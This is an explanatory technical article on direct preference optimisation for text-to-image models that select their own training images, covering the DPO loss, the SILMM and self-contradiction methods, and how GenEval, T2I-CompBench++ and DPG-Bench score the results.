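# Direct preference optimisation for text-to-image generation with images the model selects itself

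## Image generators, image judges and preference pairs

Text-to-image generation means producing a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A generator can produce an attractive picture that doesn't match the prompt, for example by drawing two cups instead of three or swapping the colours of a bench and a car. Preference training tries to correct this by taking two pictures generated for the same prompt, marking one as better, and adjusting the model to make that one more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a loss that does this without a separate reward model. It was developed for language models in 2023 and has since been applied to images.

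The better image in a preference pair is usually picked by a person or by a second model built for the job. Since 2024, several research groups have instead used the image generator itself to choose. This is possible with a unified model, which both generates images from text and answers questions about images. Such a model can generate several candidate images for one prompt, answer a question like "are there three cups?" about each of them, and sort the images by its answers. An image it accepts and one it refuses then become the chosen and rejected images of a preference pair.

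A model that scores its own images during training is a self-judge, while a separate model or a person who scores them is an external judge. Both are meant to score prompt match, which is how faithfully an image shows what the prompt asks for. Self-judging can only help if the model's skill at judging images differs from its skill at generating them. For example, if the model detects a wrong number of objects more reliably than it avoids generating one, its scores contain information that its image generation does not yet use. If it makes the same counting errors in both tasks, the preference pairs built from its scores are noise at best.

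### How a picture gets a probability

DPO needs the probability that a model assigns to a given output. A language model gives this probability directly because it writes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and assigns a probability to each token in turn. An image tokenizer puts pictures in the same form by dividing each one into a grid and replacing each cell with one code from a fixed list. A decoder can later turn the codes back into pixels.

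Janus-Pro, a unified model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how the numbers come out. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Janus-Pro*, describe a tokenizer with 16,384 codes that shrinks a 384 × 384 image by a factor of 16 on each side. That leaves a grid of 24 × 24, or 576 image tokens. The log-probability of the whole picture is then a sum over its tokens, which Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, write as

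$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{576} \log p_\theta(v_t \mid v_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the image, $v_t$ its $t$-th token and $\theta$ the model's weights. Drawing a picture takes 576 steps, one token after another. Scoring a finished picture takes a single pass through the network, because all the tokens are already known. For a sense of scale, a network that spread its probability evenly over all the codes would give each token a log-probability of about −9.7 and each picture about −5,590. DPO works with differences of a few units between sums of this size.

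To answer questions about an image, Janus-Pro uses SigLIP, a separate vision encoder that produces continuous features instead of the codes used for image generation. Generation and understanding share only the language model. Chen and colleagues keep the two encodings separate because the tasks call for different representations. When Janus-Pro scores its own image, it decodes the generated tokens to pixels and encodes those pixels with SigLIP, so the original tokens are not part of the input it judges. The model comes in two sizes, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters.

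Show-o (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the other model that experimenters most often use, starts from a language model of 1.3 billion parameters and adds 8,192 image codes to its vocabulary. It represents a 256 × 256 image as 256 tokens, and the default version uses the same tokens for generating images and answering questions. Show-o writes answers one token at a time, but it generates images by starting with every image token masked, predicting them all at once, keeping the confident predictions and masking the rest again. This takes roughly a twentieth of the steps that generating the image token by token would, but the simple sum above no longer applies. Show-o is trained to maximise the log-probability of the masked tokens given the visible ones, an objective that comes from a lower bound on the image's log-probability. A preference loss for Show-o has to use a similar substitute for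 the image's log-probability. Diffusion models, which learn to reverse a gradual noising process (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*), need yet another form of the loss.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context* (2026) presents a newer model, UniAR, which uses one tokenizer for generating and reading images, so it can read its own image tokens without encoding them again. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) finds that a tokenizer can reconstruct pictures faithfully and still yield tokens that a model has trouble learning alongside text. This difficulty carries over to any method that adjusts token probabilities, including DPO.

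### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the goal that earlier methods pursued by reinforcement learning. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, here a score for how well image $y$ matches prompt $x$. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The goal is to find the model that maximises

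$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference model. Without this penalty, training could drive the model towards a few high-scoring outputs, or towards outputs for which the reward is no longer accurate. Online reinforcement learning pursues such an objective by scoring fresh samples from the current model at each step and raising the probability of those that score above their group's average. DPO avoids this procedure by rearranging the objective algebraically.

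The optimum of this goal has a known form. The best model reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, since it sums over every possible image, and for Janus-Pro the count of possible token sequences has more than 2,400 digits. But the equation can also be read from right to left. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

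$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So any model implies a reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This reward is higher for images that the model makes more likely relative to the reference model.

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Both images belong to the same prompt, so the terms in $Z(x)$ cancel, and everything left can be computed. Write $h(y)$ for the log-ratio of an image, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when training has made that image likelier. Asking the model to make the observed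 preferences as probable as possible then yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen image and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so for any pair both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, about 0.69. If, after some training, the log-ratio is +4 for the chosen image and −2 for the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6. The implied probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.6)$, about 0.65, and the loss has fallen to about 0.44. A log-ratio of +4 means that the model is now about 55 times as likely to generate that exact image as before, which is an average increase of about 0.7% in the probability of each of its 576 tokens. A loss that stays at 0.69 means that the model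 has not learned to distinguish chosen from rejected images by their tokens.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected images. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of −1 and −7 give the same margin of 0.6 as +4 and −2, so the loss can fall even while the chosen image becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

The second concerns wrong labels. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by how badly the implied reward misorders it. In the example above, the weight is $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 0.35. If the judge had swapped the two labels, it would be $\sigma(0.6)$, or 0.65. A mislabelled pair that contradicts what the model has learned therefore gets almost twice the weight of the same pair labelled correctly. Scattered mistakes may still cancel over many pairs, but a judge that always errs in the same direction trains the model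 consistently towards that error, because the loss treats wrong labels the same way as correct ones.

### Two simpler losses

Experiments often compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means training on the chosen images alone. Minimising the SFT loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, raises the probability of the chosen images without using the rejected ones, so the comparison shows whether the rejected images help.

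SimPO keeps the pairs and drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO optimises a ratio between two models although only one of them generates anything in the end. In their text experiments, a model trained with DPO gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. Their loss compares these averages directly:

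$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen output's score should exceed the rejected one's. Dividing by length stops the loss from favouring long answers in text. In a model whose pictures all have 576 tokens, it only divides $\beta$ by 576. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, values from the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for text, the chosen picture's total log-probability must exceed the rejected picture's by 144 to meet the target. SimPO saves the memory and computation needed for a second model, but it has no explicit penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on small learning rates and varied data to limit that drift.

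### Where the pairs come from

People are the obvious source of preference pairs. The Human Preference Dataset holds some 700,000 votes on pairs of images that different generators drew for the same prompt. Such votes are slow and expensive to collect, and they concern images from models other than the one being trained. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) use human judgments indirectly, by training a judge, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 image and video examples pooled from existing preference datasets. The judge then labels new output from the model they want to improve. It first compares the candidates in pairs to split them into winners and losers. Then it scores each one separately and pairs the highest-scoring winner with the lowest-scoring loser.

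The simpler and more common method is best-of-N pairing, which samples N images for one prompt, scores them all, and pairs the highest with the lowest. Choosing the extremes makes it more likely that the judge has ordered the pair correctly, but each pair requires generating and scoring N images. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGen*, used N = 20 to train a unified model of 1.5 billion parameters. For 6,000 short prompts, they scored the images with an object detector. For another 12,000 medium and long prompts, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images and is more than four times the size of the model being trained. They broke each prompt into yes-or-no questions and scored each image by the share answered "yes". An external judge like this can pass on knowledge that the generator lacks, so the success of such pairs is weak evidence that a model could have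 picked them for itself.

The idea that a model could judge its own outputs comes from work on text. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four responses and graded each from 0 to 5 against a written list of criteria. Because the grades varied between runs, Yuan and colleagues averaged three for each response. They paired the highest-graded response with the lowest, discarded ties, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. The improved model then produced and graded the data for the next round.

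Two rounds of training used 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The model's grades also came closer to human rankings, although neither round trained it further on grading. This improvement in grading makes self-selection attractive, because a frozen judge limits how far the generator can improve, and a judge that improves along with the generator would raise that limit.

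The loop still relied on outside judgements. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to choose the grading examples for the first stage, and they had an outside model, Claude 2, compare saved versions during training to decide when to stop. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which they take as a sign that the method mostly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this weakness by having the model judge single steps of a solution instead of whole answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers some theory, but the reward in its training loop is the log-probability that the model gives its own response. That differs from a yes or no answer about the contents of a picture, which Janus-Pro also reads through a different encoder from the one it uses for generation. The text results therefore make the image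 version plausible but do not establish that it works.

### What the benchmarks measure

Three sets of test prompts recur in the image experiments, and outside models do the scoring in all of them.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is the narrowest test. It fills templates such as "a photo of two clocks" to make 553 prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and two objects with a colour each. Mask2Former, an object detector, checks which objects are in the picture, how many there are and where they are. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, identifies the colours. A picture passes only if every element is right. Janus-Pro scores 0.73 on GenEval in its small version and 0.80 in its large one. Counting is the weakest task for both, at 0.51 and 0.59.

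*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is broader, with 8,000 prompts split evenly over eight categories: colour, shape, texture, 2D spatial relations, 3D spatial relations, other relations, number, and complex scenes. Each category has 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing. BLIP-VQA, a question-answering model, scores colour, shape and texture. The detector UniDet scores positions and counts, with help from a depth estimator. CLIPScore, a measure of similarity between text and image, scores the other relations. Complex scenes get the average of the three scores.

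DPG-Bench tests how well image generators follow long, crowded descriptions. *ELLA* (2024) introduced the benchmark, which has 1,065 prompts and requires four images for each. The model mPLUG-large answers a list of questions about the images. Each prompt's score is the average over its questions, and the final score is the average of the prompt scores.

A benchmark is much less informative when its scorer also picked the training pairs. GenEval's own detector chose UniGen's short-prompt pairs, so the GenEval score of 0.78 that Tian and colleagues report partly measures how well the model learned to pass that detector's checks. Selection at test time also raises the score, because UniGen generates 20 images and submits the four it rates highest. Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a generator on its best-scoring images using a weighted form of SFT, recognised the overlap between selection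 and grading in their own work. They ran a version that used different models to select the images and to grade the results.

GenEval has also become less reliable. When it appeared, it agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% at which annotators agreed with each other. According to the abstract of its successor, GenEval 2, the original GenEval's results have since moved far from human judgment as generators advanced beyond what its detector could assess. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had failed. That audit covered only failures, so it does not show how many images GenEval wrongly passed.

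GenEval 2 uses a newer question-answering model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as its judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) adds a second judge from another model family, which answers the same questions about the same images, so a gain has to appear in both judges' scores. Researchers still use the older tests for comparison. *MoETok* (2026), from October, reports GenEval and DPG-Bench scores for a new unified model alongside its GenEval 2 results.

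## SILMM: the model writes the prompts, asks the questions and scores the images

SILMM, short for "self-improving large multimodal models", extends the self-rewarding loop from text to image generation. Qu, Li and colleagues released it in December 2024 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They say nobody had previously tried to make a unified model improve its own image generation. In each round, the model writes prompts, samples several images for each, splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, answers those questions about every image, and trains on the images that scored best and worst. The process uses no other model for scoring and no human labels, although people wrote the templates and worked examples that guide the model in writing prompts and questions.

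### Prompts and candidate images

The prompts have to be hard enough for the model to get some images wrong. Qu and colleagues therefore ask the model for prompts that combine several requirements, in four categories: attributes (colour, shape and texture), layout (positions and counts), relations such as holding or watching, and complex scenes that mix the other three. For attributes and layout, the model lists common objects, adjectives, numbers and spatial relations, and fixed templates join them into phrases such as "a brown bear and a red train". For relations and complex scenes, the model sees a few example prompts and writes more like them. Each round uses 16,000 prompts.

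These prompts look much like the test prompts of T2I-CompBench++, the benchmark on which SILMM's gains are largest. Huang and colleagues built four fifths of their colour, shape and texture prompts on the pattern "a {adj} {noun} and a {adj} {noun}", which is also one of SILMM's two attribute templates. The list of verbs in SILMM's instruction for relations is also the same. The model has to invent its own objects and combinations, but it trains on the kind of sentence that the benchmark uses to test it.

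How the model produces candidate images depends on how it represents pictures. SEED-LLaMA, one of the three models in the experiments, uses discrete image tokens. *Making LLaMA SEE and Draw with SEED Tokenizer* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a tokenizer that reduces a picture to 32 tokens drawn from 8,192 codes, compared with 576 tokens in Janus-Pro. The language model predicts these tokens in sequence, as it would words, and a frozen diffusion model turns them into pixels. Different random seeds give different token sequences, so SEED-LLaMA can generate ten candidate images for a prompt without any extra mechanism. The log-probability of each image is a sum of 32 terms, and the ordinary DPO loss applies. Emu3, a stronger model from 2024, also uses discrete tokens.

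### Scoring an image with questions

Unified models of that period were unreliable at judging whether an image matched a crowded description, particularly where positions and counts mattered. Qu and colleagues try to make this easier by having the model list the objects and relations in the prompt and turn each into a yes-or-no question that it can answer. In one example from the instruction, "a pancake on the left of a pasta" becomes three questions: whether there is a pancake, whether there is a pasta, and whether the pancake is on the left of the pasta.

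The model then looks at a candidate image $y$ and answers each question $q_i$. The score uses the probabilities behind the answers instead of the answers themselves:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,p(\text{yes}\mid y,q_i) - p(\text{no}\mid y,q_i)\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of questions for prompt $x$. The score runs from −1, when the model is certain that every answer is "no", to +1, when it is certain that every answer is "yes". The table works this out for the pancake prompt and two candidate images. All the probabilities in it are invented. The two probabilities in a cell add up to slightly less than one because a language model always leaves some probability for other words.

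| Question | Image A: yes / no | Difference | Image B: yes / no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pancake? | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Is there a pasta? | 0.90 / 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Is a pancake on the left of a pasta? | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.09 |
| **Score (mean)** | | **0.73** | | **0.41** |

Image A becomes the chosen image and image B the rejected one. The model's most likely answer is "yes" to all three questions for both images, so counting those answers would give a tie. Comparing the probabilities favours image A because the model gives "yes" a much lower probability for image B on the questions about the pasta and the positions.

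Because the score is an average, confident answers to some questions can outweigh a clear failure on another. Suppose a third image for the same prompt shows both foods very clearly but on the wrong sides, with differences of 0.95, 0.92 and −0.55. Its score is 0.44, higher than image B's, because two of the three questions are only about whether an object is present and just one is about position.

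SEED-LLaMA uses best-of-N pairing with N = 10, which gives one preference pair per prompt. Training runs for 1,000 steps using the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.2$ and LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The trained model then becomes the reference model for the next round, which starts from new prompts. Qu and colleagues ran three rounds.

### Models that output continuous features

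DreamLLM, the third model, outputs a matrix of 64 continuous feature vectors for each prompt instead of image tokens, and a diffusion decoder turns the matrix into an image. This makes preference training difficult for two reasons. The same prompt always yields the same features, so there are no alternatives to compare. The DPO loss also requires output probabilities, but the model produces a single matrix rather than a probability distribution over matrices.

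Qu and colleagues want to train the language model, which they expect to understand complicated prompts better than the text encoders in diffusion models do. The pictures being compared must therefore differ because of the language model's output. Rerunning the decoder with fresh random noise would produce different pictures from the same features, so a preference between them could train only the decoder. Their method, DropDiv, varies the features using dropout, which sets a random part of a network's internal activations to zero. Developers normally use dropout only during training. DropDiv adds it to some of the last layers of the language model and keeps it on during generation, so each pass produces a somewhat different feature matrix and a different picture.

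More dropout gives more varied images but can make them worse. Qu and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt, adding imaginative detail to it, and adding random noise to the model's input embeddings. DropDiv produced better candidates than these methods for attributes, relations and complex scenes, but not for layout.

For the missing probability, they assume that feature matrices are scattered around the model's actual output in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with equal spread in every direction. Under this assumption, the log-probability of a matrix is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the output. A nearby matrix counts as likely and a distant one as unlikely, and distances can replace the log-probabilities in DPO. The resulting loss, kernel-based continuous DPO or KC-DPO, is

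$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KC-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\,\big[-k(H,H_w) + k(H_r,H_w) + k(H,H_l) - k(H_r,H_l)\big]\Big),$$

averaged over all pairs. $H$ is the matrix that the model in training outputs for the prompt, $H_r$ is the reference model's output, and $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the matrices behind the chosen and rejected images. The function $k$ measures distance, and $\gamma$ is a constant that plays the part of $\beta$ in ordinary DPO (here it has nothing to do with the margin in SimPO). The first two terms in the brackets take the place of the chosen image's log-ratio: together they are positive when the model has moved closer to the chosen features than the reference model is. The last two terms reward moving away from the rejected features.

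As in ordinary DPO, the loss starts at 0.69. Suppose, again with invented distances, that the reference output lies 0.10 from both matrices and training brings the model's output to 0.06 from the chosen one and 0.12 from the rejected one. The bracket is then 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. With $\gamma = 3$, the value used in the experiments, the implied probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.18)$, or about 0.54, and the loss falls to 0.61.

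The results depend heavily on the choice of $k$. The Gaussian argument leads to Euclidean distance between the full matrices, which raised DreamLLM's attribute score on T2I-CompBench++ only from 22.94 to 23.65. Averaging the 64 vectors into one and using cosine distance raised it to 34.85. Taking the maximum instead gave 29.18, but the score for relations dropped from 28.76 to 18.72 and the score for complex scenes almost halved. The derivation therefore explains the shape of the loss, but the distance function that improves the model came from trial and error.

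The same experiments also tested SFT on the chosen features. With averaged features and cosine distance, it scored 23.12, almost the same as the starting model. Without averaging, SFT ruined the model, and the layout score fell below 1. At least in this setting, almost all of the useful training signal came from the rejected images, though a loss based on distances may behave differently from one based on token probabilities.

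DreamLLM also needed more pairs than SEED-LLaMA. It generated 30 images for each prompt and paired each of the ten best with each of the ten worst, giving 100 pairs. Qu and colleagues chose this number after a scaling study in which both models generated 30 images per prompt and the number of pairs rose from 1 to 100. The two models responded differently, and the researchers suggest this is because a continuous feature space, like DreamLLM's, is larger and needs denser examples to keep training stable. Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 16,000 helped both models.

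The quality gap between the images in a pair also mattered. After one round, DreamLLM's average attribute score was 26.9 when the rejected images came from the middle of the ranking (places 14 to 24 out of 30) and 34.85 when they came from the bottom. The counting score was slightly lower with rejected images from the bottom, at 40.1 compared with 41.5.

### Results on three models

The table shows scores before and after SILMM. T2I-CompBench++ scores are on a scale of 0 to 100. TIFA, another benchmark, uses a question-answering model to check images for 4,081 prompts against about 25,800 prepared questions.

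| Test | SEED-LLaMA | DreamLLM | Emu3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench++, attributes | 19.20 → 39.60 | 22.94 → 39.94 | 44.79 → 59.71 |
| T2I-CompBench++, layout | 20.29 → 25.11 | 23.74 → 27.63 | 32.30 → 36.03 |
| T2I-CompBench++, relations | 28.86 → 29.82 | 28.76 → 29.00 | 30.15 → 30.51 |
| T2I-CompBench++, complex | 21.46 → 28.28 | 23.01 → 26.43 | 31.32 → 33.93 |
| DPG-Bench | 47.12 → 57.31 | 53.93 → 64.22 | 74.19 → 77.45 |
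| TIFA | 66.74 → 73.74 | 69.91 → 75.38 | 81.86 → 85.11 |

These scores are now out of date. Even at the time, the specialised generator DALL-E 3 had 70.09 on attributes, and SEED-LLaMA and DreamLLM remained below the older SDXL (52.88) after training. SEED-LLaMA's score doubled from a very low base, which Qu and colleagues suggest is one reason it gained more than DreamLLM. The gains on DPG-Bench are perhaps better evidence that the model learned something general, because that benchmark's prompts average 84 tokens and are very different from the short templates used in training.

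Most of the improvement came in the first round. SEED-LLaMA's attribute score rose from 19.2 to 36.7, then to 38.5 and 39.6. DreamLLM's rose from 22.9 to 34.9, then to 39.8 and 39.9. On TIFA, both models scored slightly lower after the third round than after the second. Qu and colleagues expect the gains to level off because the model has limited ability to write prompts, write questions, answer them and draw images. They evaluated the images but not the self-judge's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the judge improved from round to round, as the text model's grading did in Yuan and colleagues' work.

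### Why layout and relations gained little

Qu and colleagues give two explanations. First, a model that almost never draws an arrangement correctly has no good image to choose. SEED-LLaMA started with a score of 5.72 out of 100 on two-dimensional positions. If we read that score as a success rate and treat the candidates as independent, more than half of the prompts would yield no correct image in ten, and the "chosen" image would be the least bad failure. Second, judging is harder here, since models of this kind were weak at spatial relations and counting. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later compared the yes-or-no answers of a different model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, with those of a stronger model. Consistent with the second explanation, the two agreed 91% of the time on attribute prompts but 80% on layout prompts.

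SEED-LLaMA's image codes may also have limited the rise in its layout score. The model generates and processes images through 32 codes, which Ge and colleagues designed to be independent of fixed positions in the picture. The codes can't be the main cause of the small gains, however, because DreamLLM doesn't use them and its layout score rose even less.

The tests also differ in ways that favour attributes. To score an attribute prompt, Huang and colleagues ask BLIP-VQA about each object with its attribute ("a green bench?", "a red car?") and multiply the probabilities of "yes". SILMM selects its training images with nearly the same questions and calculation, but uses a different model to answer them. The layout scores come from an object detector, which doesn't resemble the training signal in this way. Relations are measured with CLIPScore, which Qu and colleagues note is less sensitive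 than the other measures. In their own comparison, DALL-E 3 was far ahead of DreamLLM on attributes but scored only 30.03 on relations against DreamLLM's 28.76. A model could therefore get much better at drawing people who hold or watch things without raising its CLIPScore much.

### Does the selection do the work?

A model might improve simply because it trains on 16,000 more prompts and its own images, regardless of which image is labelled "chosen". Qu and colleagues tested this on DreamLLM by changing how the images were scored. The results below are from T2I-CompBench++ and DPG-Bench after one round of training.

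| How images were scored | Attributes | Layout | Relations | Complex | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.94 | 23.74 | 28.76 | 23.01 | 53.93 |
| Random scores | 23.41 | 24.81 | 28.67 | 22.95 | 53.89 |
| Share of "yes" answers | 25.36 | 23.51 | 28.73 | 24.00 | 54.68 |
| Probability of "yes" minus "no" | 34.85 | 25.51 | 28.82 | 25.31 | 60.95 |

On attributes, random scores added half a point, while scores based on the probability difference added almost twelve. On DPG-Bench, random scores added nothing and the real ones added seven points. The self-judge's preferences therefore contain information about prompt match that the generator wasn't using, which self-selection needs in order to help.

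Random scores raised the layout result by 1.07 points and the full method raised it by 1.77, so more than half of the gain appeared without any meaningful selection. Scoring by the share of "yes" answers left layout slightly below the untrained model. These differences are small and all come from one model, so the ablation is not good evidence that the self-judge caused DreamLLM's improvement on positions and counts.

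Counting "yes" answers recovered only about a fifth of the attribute gain, although it uses the same model, questions and images. This is probably because of ties. An attribute prompt typically yields one or two questions, so a count can sort 30 images into three groups at most, and the choice within a group is arbitrary, whereas probabilities rank all 30. A model can therefore be a useful judge of its own images even when its yes-or-no answers alone are not yet useful, provided that its confidence falls when an image gets worse.

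By comparison, splitting the prompt into questions contributed little. When Qu and colleagues added a question mark to the whole prompt and used that as the only question, the attribute score was 33.66, against 34.85 with separate questions, and the DPG-Bench score was 60.13, against 60.95. The single question scored slightly higher on layout, 25.93 against 25.51. That would fit the averaging problem in the pancake example, but the difference is too small to be good evidence for it.

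### SILMM on a newer model

Oh and colleagues later ran SILMM on both sizes of Janus-Pro as a baseline for their own method. The average score for colour, shape and texture again rose, from 28.9 to 45.8 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 41.8 to 58.4 for the 7-billion one, gains close to Emu3's. Other results were weaker. The larger model's score for complex scenes fell from 38.7 to 37.3, and its GenEval score stayed at 0.80. The smaller model's GenEval score rose from 0.73 to 0.75. DPG-Bench scores rose by less than a point for each model.

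GenEval's prompts are as short as SILMM's, so unfamiliar sentences can't explain the flat result. It is partly because the larger Janus-Pro already got 89% of GenEval's single-colour prompts right, which left little room for improvement. On prompts that give two objects a colour each, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.71, while position slipped from 0.78 to 0.77 and counting rose by only 0.01. Oh and colleagues partly attribute the result to the preference pairs, because in a sizeable share of the pairs Janus-Pro built this way, both images passed and failed the same questions.

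## Han and colleagues: one yes-or-no question selects both images

SILMM splits each prompt into several questions, although a single question about the whole prompt gave DreamLLM almost the same gain. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a single question in *Self-Contradiction as Self-Improvement*. They released the paper in July 2025, revised it heavily in September, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*. The first version trains Janus-Pro on one category of prompts. The revision covers more categories and adds Show-o.

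### How the model picks a pair

The model generates ten images for a prompt. For each image, it then answers whether the image describes the prompt, with "1" for yes and "0" for no. The chosen image is the one with the highest probability of "1" among those answered yes, and the rejected image is the one with the highest probability of "0" among those answered no.

Take the prompt "a wooden chair and a metal lamp", with invented probabilities:

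| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1" | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Probability of "0" | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

The model accepts six of the ten images and refuses four. Image 1 becomes the chosen image and image 9 becomes the rejected one. The other eight are not used.

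The two probabilities add up to almost one, so the rule picks practically the same pair as best-of-N pairing on the probability of "1". The rule also requires the model to accept at least one image and refuse at least one. A prompt drops out of training if the model refuses all ten images, which leaves no chosen image, or accepts all ten, which leaves no rejected image. SILMM would keep the prompt in both cases, and if all ten images were failures, it would train the model towards the least bad one. Han and colleagues avoid that but lose many prompts. In their first experiment, on 700 prompts about three-dimensional arrangements, the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro produced both accepted and refused images for only 49.7% of the prompts.

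Han and colleagues train one version of the model with SFT and another with DPO. For DPO, they add the SFT loss on the chosen image to the usual loss. This is a common way to stabilise training, and it also discourages the chosen image from becoming less likely. In both cases they update only the language model and leave the image encoders and the generation head unchanged. When they also trained the connecting layers and the vision encoder, SFT did no better.

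### How often a model refuses its own images

Han and colleagues measure the disagreement between drawing and judging with the non-unified score, or non-unification score. The model draws one image for each test prompt and answers the same question about it. The score is the share of images the model rejects. VILA-U, a unified model with 7 billion parameters, rejects up to 58% of its own images. On T2I-CompBench++, Janus-Pro-7B rejects 26% on average, ranging from 2% for relations such as holding or watching to 43% for textures.

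A refusal means that either the generator or the judge has made a mistake. The method needs most of these mistakes to be the generator's, because otherwise the model would learn to avoid good pictures. To check this, Han and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judge the images that Janus-Pro refused, and its judgements matched more than 85% of the refusals. They conclude that Janus-Pro judges images better than it draws them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) formalises the same idea for language models, using a "generation–verification gap" that largely determines how far a model can improve itself.

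The agreement on refusals supports only half of that conclusion, since a model can refuse bad images correctly and still accept many equally bad ones. Han and colleagues' GenEval results suggest that this happens with counting. Janus-Pro-7B gets 61.5% of the counting prompts right by GenEval's measure but refuses only 2.5% of its counting images. Even if GenEval's object detector wrongly fails some images, the model must be accepting many with the wrong number of objects.

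For the same reason, a low non-unification score is hard to interpret. It can come from a generator that rarely makes mistakes or from a judge that rarely rejects an image. Show-o scores below 1% on T2I-CompBench++ even though its images have many faults, so it finds few pairs to train on.

### SFT improved Janus-Pro and DPO hardly changed it

The revised paper reports these scores on six categories of T2I-CompBench++:

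| Category | Janus-Pro-7B, start | SFT | DPO | Show-o, start | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 38.63 | 53.93 | 40.98 | 66.80 | 73.26 | 69.97 |
| Shape | 33.49 | 38.63 | 33.49 | 52.72 | 59.53 | 55.45 |
| Colour | 53.22 | 73.41 | 51.72 | 72.50 | 72.93 | 73.67 |
| Position | 16.81 | 23.73 | 16.49 | 39.31 | 42.66 | 42.59 |
| Other relations | 31.40 | 31.45 | 31.32 | 31.43 | 31.32 | 31.61 |
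| Complex scenes | 37.73 | 38.57 | 38.61 | 35.17 | 36.33 | 35.71 |
| **Overall** | **35.21** | **43.29** | **35.44** | **49.66** | **52.67** | **51.50** |

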